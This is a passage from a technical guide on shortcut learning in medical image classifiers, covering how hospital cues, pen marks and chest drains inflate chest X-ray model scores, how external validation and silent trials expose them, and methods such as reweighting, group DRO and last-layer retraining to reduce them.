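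The 0.815 at Indiana is higher than both 0.733 and 0.805. It is also the best Indiana score of the three networks, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Training on both hospitals may well have helped. The advantage from knowing which hospital an image came from did not carry over, and a developer should never have counted that as skill at finding pneumonia.

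### How well a network recognises the hospital

The researchers also trained a network to identify the source of each X-ray. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (over 99.9% for both), and for about 96% of those from Indiana.

The side markers, metal tokens that technicians place on the patient, differed between hospitals and made the source easy to recognise. Covering them would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. They suggest that image processing or file compression may differ slightly between hospitals.

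Departments within one hospital can differ too. A network correctly identified whether Mount Sinai X-rays came from the inpatient or emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The same confounding can therefore occur on a smaller scale when a hospital trains a model only on its own data.

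### Changing the pneumonia rate at each hospital

Zech's team then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group. The third column of the table gives the AUC, calculated from the rates, of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

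| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, on both hospitals | Network, at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The internal score rose as the rates became more unequal, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the score changed when the researchers changed the suspected cause.

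The Indiana scores seem to fall as the internal scores rise, which would mean that learning to recognize the hospital made the network worse at reading lungs, as gradient starvation would predict. But with 39 cases, each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so the fall may be partly chance.

### When the other hospital has the same artefact

External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the second hospital. Drains can keep working as a shortcut because doctors at both hospitals use them. The models that Jiménez-Sánchez's team trained on Stanford images had an AUC of 0.744 on a mixed set of NIH images, but only 0.655 on the untreated patients in the same data. A developer who saw only the first figure might accept it as a normal loss for a new hospital, when the external test had overstated the models' performance in the same way as the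 internal one.

*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the Zech study, gives portable X-ray machines as another example. Technicians everywhere use them for patients too ill to leave their beds. A model that associates portable images with pneumonia could do well at many hospitals while contributing little, since the staff already know which patients are confined to bed. A cue like this may also explain part of the performance that DeGrave's COVID-19 models kept on outside data.

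A second archive of scanned films would be a poor test of the pen-mark model if radiologists there also drew on them. Before scoring the model, the team should count the outside images with pen marks, as in the data audit. If it finds any, it can score the unmarked images separately or ask for files straight from the X-ray machine.

### When the score falls for another reason

A lower score at a second hospital may not be caused by a shortcut. In the Zech study, the three sources differed in their patients and labels as well as their scanners. Indiana's X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. A program labelled a Mount Sinai image positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. The score at the second hospital can also be higher, for example if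 a doctor there picked clear cases and labelled them by hand.

A drop in score at a second hospital is easier to interpret alongside the score of a model trained there. The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, a loss of 0.085. But the network trained at the NIH only reached 0.750 on NIH images. More than half of the loss might therefore be due to harder images or noisier labels at the NIH, and only the remaining 0.033 to moving the model. In the other direction, the raw drop understated the problem, because the NIH network lost only 0.055 on moving to Mount Sinai but scored 0.107 below the network trained there. This comparison is rough, because the two training sets differed in size and the intervals at the NIH overlap.

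Several checks can narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| File format or image processing | Run both hospitals' images through identical steps and score again |
| Labelling | Have the same radiologists relabel a sample from each hospital by one rule |
| Patients | Compare scores within similar groups, such as outpatients of the same age |
| Scanners | Compare scanners within one hospital, among patients with similar disease |
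| A missing artefact | Score images with and without it, or add it to the new images |

File format is the first thing to check because the check is quick and a mismatch can make a sound model fail. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 on new patients at the hospital, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and their blocked kidneys were more often on the right, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before scoring them raised the AUC to 0.84 without age and side, and to 0.85 with them.

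Even then, the model's specificity at the chosen threshold was 26% to 32%, compared with 69% in the original test. The ranking had recovered, but the threshold no longer suited the images, much as in the earlier log-odds example.

The effects of patients and scanners are harder to separate. In Kooi's lung CT example, a model's score differed by scanner manufacturer and by nodule size. If one manufacturer's patients happened to have larger nodules, either difference could have explained the other. Splitting the data by both at once would help, given enough cases. The developers instead measured the sharpness of each image, found that performance varied with it, and trained the model on sharpened and blurred copies.

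### Dividing the data by date or by hospital

A team without outside data can imitate external validation by splitting its own data by date, training the model on older images and testing it on newer ones. This can reveal a cue that changed over time, such as a scanner the hospital replaced. For pen marks, the best date to split on would be the day the hospital stopped using film. If radiologists kept drawing on images the same way throughout, a split by date would not reveal the shortcut.

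Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on the first set, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran from March 2020 to January 2022. The periods overlap for most of a year, so time alone may not explain the drop. The result shows that a model can perform considerably worse on another set of X-rays from the same institution.

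In a split by hospital, the team trains on all hospitals but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. The team should report every hospital's score, because an average would hide the worst one. It should also calculate the AUC within each hospital, not just on the pooled images, because a pooled AUC like the 0.931 can be misleading.

### Silent trials

All these tests use stored images, and the pen marks got into the data when images were stored. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on new patients' images as they arrive, so it receives exactly what it would in use, at the same moment. Its mistakes can't harm anyone because the staff treating those patients don't see its output. The team later compares the output with each patient's eventual diagnosis.

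With the pen-mark model, the team would see a drop in the share of X-rays flagged before they had any confirmed diagnoses. A model that reads only the mark flags 22% of the images in the invented collection. It would flag none of the live X-rays, which have no pen marks, and somebody would notice within a day. A model that uses both ink and anatomy would also flag far fewer patients than expected.

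This works only if the model receives the images live, before a radiologist has annotated them. If the trial's software collects them from the archive each night, some may already have annotations, just as a sepsis patient's record may already show antibiotics. The confirmed diagnosis should also come from a source other than the marks, such as a later CT scan or biopsy.

Kwong and colleagues discovered the JPEG problem in a silent trial between August and December 2020. They repaired the model and retrained it with the trial's data included, so they could no longer use those patients as an independent test. In a second silent trial, on new patients, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92.

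A recent trial on chest X-rays was much larger but included fewer checks. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran a commercial system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Over two months in 2024, it processed 13,802 X-rays of patients referred by family doctors. The researchers wanted to decide which of the system's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. They chose 32, which would have prioritised 21.6% of the X-rays.

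The researchers did not follow these patients to see who had cancer, and assumed that 1% did. That assumption barely affects the estimated specificity of 79%. The sensitivity of 96% comes from a separate set of 1,282 archived X-rays of confirmed cancers, all of which a radiologist had already reported as abnormal. The live part of the trial therefore shows how much work the system would create, but it couldn't have revealed a shortcut that raised the sensitivity on archived images. Some of the authors worked for the system's supplier.

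*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the models' outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Adelaide University's announcement of the review in *Nature Health*. An international project called CANAIRI is writing them. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

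Guidance exists for the steps before and after this one. The Greater Manchester team first ran its system in shadow mode, in line with deployment guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body. Basar's team followed STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI covers the first studies in which clinicians see a model's output, SPIRIT-AI covers clinical trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers clinical trial reports.

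*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes performance on subsets of patients as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Even a silent trial can involve the FDA's rules. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* explains that an American ethics board has to decide whether the system being tested is legally a medical device. The guide also says the team should compare subgroups during the silent trial and try the model on difficult inputs, such as images with severe distortion from metal implants.

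A hospital shouldn't take FDA authorization as proof that someone has done all this. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Some manufacturers may have run silent trials without registering them, so the figure doesn't show how many devices went untested. A buyer can ask the manufacturer for its results, including the score on untreated patients or unmarked images.

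### What to monitor after release

A model that passes a silent trial can still fail later, when the hospital buys a scanner or updates the software that exports its images. The share of patients flagged is the quickest thing to monitor, because it needs no diagnoses. If a model normally flags 22% of 1,000 X-rays a week, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about 2.6 percentage points. The team should keep separate counts for each scanner and department, since a change in one may hardly affect the total. It should also record the file format, beam direction and average brightness of incoming images, which would have revealed the change from JPEG to PNG on the first day.

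A steady share of flagged X-rays doesn't prove that the model is flagging the right patients. To check that, the team needs confirmed diagnoses, which take longer to collect. If 1% of patients have the disease, 1,000 X-rays a week yield about ten cases, so collecting the 140 needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity takes about 14 weeks, and longer for a subgroup.

Releasing the model also changes the labels. A radiologist who sees that the model has flagged pneumonia may be more inclined to write "pneumonia" in the report, so a score based on reports partly measures the model's agreement with its own output. To avoid this, the hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the model's output, or use diagnoses from later tests.

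*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology review, adds safety incidents, unequal performance between patient groups and changes in medical practice to the list of things to monitor. Changes in practice matter for models that rely on shortcuts. If doctors at a hospital began to treat more collapsed lungs without a drain, a model that relied on drains would get worse even if the scanners and software stayed the same.

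Somebody also has to decide what to do when a figure changes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on deployed medical models, found many proposals for reporting problems and withdrawing models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do this. Before release, a team can at least decide what change in the flag rate or sensitivity would lead it to switch the model off, and who has the authority to do so.

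## Removing the artefact or the model's reliance on it

The right fix depends on what the team knows about the artefact and whether they can still change the images. Replacing the marked images with unmarked ones is safest, because a model can't learn to use pen marks that aren't there.

### Getting images without the mark

The best replacement for a marked X-ray is the original file from the machine, copied before a radiologist opens it. The label can still come from the radiologist's report, since only the image has to predate the reading. If no such copy exists, the team may be able to export the images again without the annotation layer, or clean the films and rescan them.

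The team should rescan the unmarked films too. If it rescans only the marked films and the new scanner makes slightly brighter pictures, the model will use brightness as a shortcut instead of ink. In the invented collection used earlier, 82% of the rescanned films would belong to ill patients.

Deleting the marked images is quicker, but it would leave only 200 of the 2,000 images of ill patients in that collection, and probably few of those would show obvious disease.

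### Covering the mark without making a new one

A team that can't get clean copies can crop, cover or fill in the artefact. Cropping works for side markers and borders if every image gets the same crop. It rarely works for ink, which is often on the lung.

Suppose the team puts a black box over every pen mark and leaves the other images alone. The boxes now appear on 90% of ill patients' images and 5% of healthy patients' images, as the ink did, so a model that detects boxes has the same AUC as one that detects ink, 0.925. To avoid this, the team can put a box on every image, copying the size and position for each unmarked image from a randomly chosen marked one. Even then, the boxes will hide disease more often in ill patients, because radiologists draw close to what they have found.

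Filling the gap with artificial tissue hides less, but the software may leave traces, so the team should also fill random patches on unmarked images. It can then train a network to tell which of the repaired images once had ink, using only healthy patients so that the network can't rely on signs of disease. An AUC well above 0.5 would suggest that traces remain.

The model also has to be retrained on the repaired images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that a blank area can itself be a cue. In their example, a network that has learned to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 may lean towards 1 when the digit is blacked out, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. Similarly, in the earlier log-odds example, a missing pen mark lowered a patient's score by 2.25, so erasing the ink without retraining the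 model would extend that error to more patients.

### Reweighting the four groups

Some artefacts can't be covered, such as a drain that crosses the lung. If the team knows which images have the artefact, it can change how much each image counts in training. It sorts the images into four groups by artefact and disease and gives each group the weight

weight = (share of images with this label × share with this artefact status) / share of images in this group.

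In the invented collection, 20% of patients are ill and 22% of images have marks.

| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, marked | 1,800 | 0.24 | 440 |
| Ill, unmarked | 200 | 7.8 | 1,560 |
| Healthy, marked | 400 | 4.4 | 1,760 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 7,600 | 0.82 | 6,240 |

After weighting, marked images make up 22% of the total weight for both ill and healthy patients, so the mark no longer predicts disease. But the 200 unmarked images of ill patients now carry most of that group's weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 2,000 images of ill patients provide only about as much information as 326 equally weighted ones, and a large network could memorise the 200 unmarked images.

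Rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups, has much the same effect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared it with more elaborate methods. The networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis correctly in 95% of cases. One method was adversarial training, which penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from its internal features. Another was disentanglement, which splits those features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.

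| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, sex unrelated to disease | AUC, relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Disentanglement | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Disentanglement and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement here. The table shows disentanglement using distance correlation as the measure of dependence. With another measure, MINE, disentanglement reached 0.85 on the reversed test without rebalancing, but needed many more training steps. In a second experiment, on retinal scans with artificial noise as the shortcut, the combination had a clearer advantage on the reversed test, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

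### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses the same four groups but changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, g for one of the four groups, n_g for the number of images in that group, and ℓ for the loss on an image xᵢ with label yᵢ.

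The invented collection shows why this discourages the use of ink. One model gives every marked image an 82% probability of illness and every unmarked image 2.6%. Another uses no information from the images and gives each one 50%.

| Group | Loss using ink alone | Loss answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, marked | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ill, unmarked | 3.66 | 0.69 |
| Healthy, marked | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 0.03 | 0.69 |
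| Average over all images | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The ink model is far better on average but far worse in its worst group. No rule based on ink alone can get the worst group's loss below 0.69, so a model trained with group DRO has to learn something about lungs to get lower than that.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that group DRO fails if the network can fit its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. The paper tested this on the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, where blond men are rare. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops the network from memorising rare images, group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Average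 accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network's earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into a score. Kirichenko's team found that a network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned good features for the real task. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background always matched the type of bird. Accuracy was 38.4% on the group of photographs where the networks did worst, but the same networks reached 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

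Their repair, last-layer retraining, has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the images in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from the four groups.
3. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these images, which amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes.

For the pen marks, 100 images from each group might be enough to try the method. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned to recognise disease, as gradient starvation would predict. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case in the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles described earlier. They could not recover the vehicle well from the features when the digit always agreed with the label, but they could when it agreed 99% of the time. The bird networks had also started with features learned from a large set of everyday photographs,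 which may have helped.

### Labels and recent comparisons

| Remedy | Images that need an artefact label | Label needed in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or rebalancing | All training images | No |
| Group DRO | All training images | No |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | No |
| Separate recalibration | A validation set | Yes |

The last row is a recent proposal. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network as it is and correct its scores separately for X-rays with and without a chest drain. In log-odds, the idea is

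new score = old score + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π_g/(1 − π_g)),

where π_g is the share of ill patients in that group and π is one common share used for both groups. With π at 20%, the correction in the invented collection is −2.89 for marked images and +2.25 for unmarked ones, which exactly cancels what the model had added for the mark. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. For pen marks this is easy, because no new image has any.

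They tested it on collapsed lungs in CheXpert, with training data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 25% of the other cases.

| Method | AUC where the drain helps | AUC where the drain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary training, then separate recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The recalibrated scores suggest that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs and that its reliance on drains was hiding it. With only 100 test images, 25 in each group, an AUC of 0.73 is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. The correction can also go too far. For MedSigLIP, a large pretrained model, it lowered the first score from 0.89 to 0.76 and raised the second from 0.57 to 0.87, so the model now did better where the drain was misleading.

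These comparisons don't give a reliable ranking of the methods. Adversarial training did much worse than rebalancing in Müller and Berens's study, but an adversarial method was the best of the existing training methods that Kina and Petersen tried. Neither study tested group DRO. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which trains a network to imitate an unbiased "teacher" network, compared its method with group DRO but didn't tune group DRO for its data. That is a weak test because group DRO depends so heavily on its settings.

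A team without artefact labels for its training images can try "just train twice". This method trains one model, finds the training images that model gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. With pen marks, the misclassified images would mostly be the 600 that show ink without disease or disease without ink. The team still needs some images with artefact labels to choose the method's settings.

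All these methods are also sensitive to wrong labels. If someone overlooks the ink on 10% of the marked images of ill patients, 180 marked images are added to the 200 that really are unmarked. Nearly half the images meant to teach the model to find disease without ink then have ink on them. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined five X-rays from the NIH collection with automatically generated drain labels, and found a drain in three that were labelled as having none.

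### Showing the model where to look

If the team doesn't know which artefact is responsible, it can still tell the model where the disease is. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, had radiologists draw boxes around the signs of nine conditions on 34,501 chest X-rays. They trained one model, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for the whole image, and another, CheXDet, on the boxes. CheXNet's AUC for fractures was 0.93 on held-out images, but much lower on two outside collections:

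| Fracture AUC | NIH images | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, yes-or-no labels | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| CheXDet, boxes | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The boxes probably helped, but the two models also differed in design, and CheXDet received larger images, 768 pixels wide instead of 512. Shrinking an image can hide a fracture, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the boxes. A fair comparison would require training the same design on images of the same size, with and without the boxes.

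Drawing boxes on tens of thousands of X-rays takes a lot of radiologists' time. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses lung outlines, which a program can draw. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these outlines from the classifier's heat maps. The classifier learns to diagnose the X-ray and to produce heat maps that the discriminator mistakes for lung outlines. The outlines and the discriminator are needed only during training.

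The team reports that the heat maps focused more on the lungs and the predictions were more stable. The change in the heat maps is weak evidence that the shortcuts have gone, because the training rewarded maps that focused on the lungs. The discriminator also receives only the map, without the X-ray, so a lung-shaped map that doesn't fit the patient could still pass. A team that trains a model this way can no longer use the heat map as an independent check.

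Boxes and lung outlines would do little about pen marks, because a radiologist's circle around a tumour is inside the lung and usually inside the box too.

### Learning from reports instead of labels

In 2022, training on images together with text looked like a way to avoid shortcuts without labelling them. The method, CLIP, trains a network to match each X-ray with its written report. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, reasoned that such a network might ignore marks that the reports don't mention. They chose a symbol for each of five conditions and marked the training X-rays with symbols that usually matched the diagnosis. They trained an ordinary network and a CLIP network on these images, then trained both further on a small set of clean ones.

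| Network | AUC, no symbols | AUC, symbols help | AUC, symbols mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before clean images | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary, after | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, before clean images | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP, after | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The CLIP network did use the symbols at first, as its 0.165 shows, but it unlearned them more easily. Misleading symbols still lowered its AUC by about 0.16.

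Later work on real artefacts has been less encouraging. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six CLIP-based models and found that all did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain than on those with one. One likely reason is that radiologists mention drains in their reports, so training a network to match images to text can teach it to look for drains.

Pedersen and colleagues studied one of these models, MedCLIP, by training small classifiers on its internal features. Their AUC was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. The gap is small, but the drain couldn't help rank patients within either group, because everyone in a group had the same drain status. The classifiers were overconfident, and their confidence rose in MedCLIP's later layers in a pattern the researchers consider consistent with use of the drain. Because the drain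 labels are faulty, this evidence is suggestive at most.

### Removing features inside the network

A more direct approach is to find the part of the network that responds to the artefact and switch it off. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified a component that directed about a third of its attention to annotations in 62% of clinical X-rays. Switching it off in two classifiers affected the results for annotated X-rays no more than for the others. The paper attributes this to the networks spreading information over many components, but the component may also have had little influence on the diagnosis. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a similar result for eight features of an aircraft classifier. Hiding the relevant parts of the picture affected the predictions, but suppressing single features changed little.

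Researchers at the company Goodfire tried to reduce the model's reliance on a whole set of features. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier on 1,152 CheXpert X-rays. Half showed a collapsed lung with a drain and half showed neither. Reweighting and group DRO can't work on such data, because two of the four groups are empty. The researchers kept the main network, RAD-DINO, frozen and trained only a last layer. Their procedure had four steps:

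1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites RAD-DINO's internal numbers as 12,288 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing.
2. Select the 120 features most closely associated with the label. Show a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, five X-rays for each feature with the active area highlighted, and ask how likely the feature is to be a false cue.
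3. Use the worst-rated features to sort other X-rays into likely and unlikely to contain the cue. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, *v*, in RAD-DINO's internal numbers, and further directions capture other variation between them.
4. Train the last layer with a penalty for responding to these directions.

In its simplest form, with one direction, the training goal is

loss + λ × (w · v)²,

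where *w* is the last layer's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product w · v is how much the score changes when the internal numbers move one step in the direction of the cue. The drain therefore remains visible to the network, but the last layer has a reason not to use it.

The language model chose 38 features when asked only about false cues in general. They included drains, electrode wires, black image borders and text burned into the top of the X-ray. The method might therefore also detect pen marks, but nobody has tested that.

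With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%. A last layer trained on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that figure. However, 56% is barely better than guessing between two answers. Each group had only 25 test patients, so the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 37% to 73%.

The procedure was also only partly automatic. The language model was never given drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the X-rays in step 3 and to choose the settings. A team dealing with an unlabelled cue would have to do without this help. The researchers did not test the classifier on another hospital's images.

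### Checking the repaired model

Fixing one shortcut can introduce a new error, as RoentMod's retraining did, or strengthen another shortcut. Suppose 80% of the unmarked ill patients in the invented collection came from hospital B, where radiologists rarely draw on films, but only 10% of the marked ones did. Among healthy patients, 20% came from B whether or not their films were marked. Before reweighting, 17% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones are from B, so knowing the hospital barely helps predict illness. Reweighting makes the unmarked ill patients count for more, which raises B's share of the ill to about 65%. Predicting illness from the hospital alone now gives an AUC of 0.72. The team therefore has to repeat its data audit with the new weights.

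A network can also keep the same shortcut in a different form. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised a network for using the background in bird photographs and allowed all its layers to change. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the network began to encode the background in another direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps largely prevented this. They also tried a standard method for erasing the background from a middle layer. A simple detector could then hardly find the background there, but a more flexible one still could, with an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, simple detectors worked again. If a single test no longer finds a cue, the test may be too limited to detect it.

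A successful repair usually lowers the score on the old test set, where the artefact is still informative. In the earlier bell-curve example, removing the model's reliance on the ink would lower the AUC from 0.975 to 0.86. A team that chooses between versions by the old score will reject the repair. But rebalancing raised the old score in the study by Müller and Berens, where sex and disease were much less closely related in the original test set than in training. The team should decide before the repair which score will count, such as the AUC on unmarked images.

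The repaired model then has to pass the image edit tests, subgroup tests and external validation again, on images that weren't used in the repair. Such images can be scarce. If the team uses 100 of its 200 unmarked images of ill patients to retrain the last layer, only 100 are left for testing, and a sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Each further round of repairs judged on those 100 images makes the result less trustworthy, because the team will tend to keep whichever version happens to do well on them. The team can avoid the shortage by collecting new X-rays, copied from the machine before anyone reads them so that they have no pen marks.
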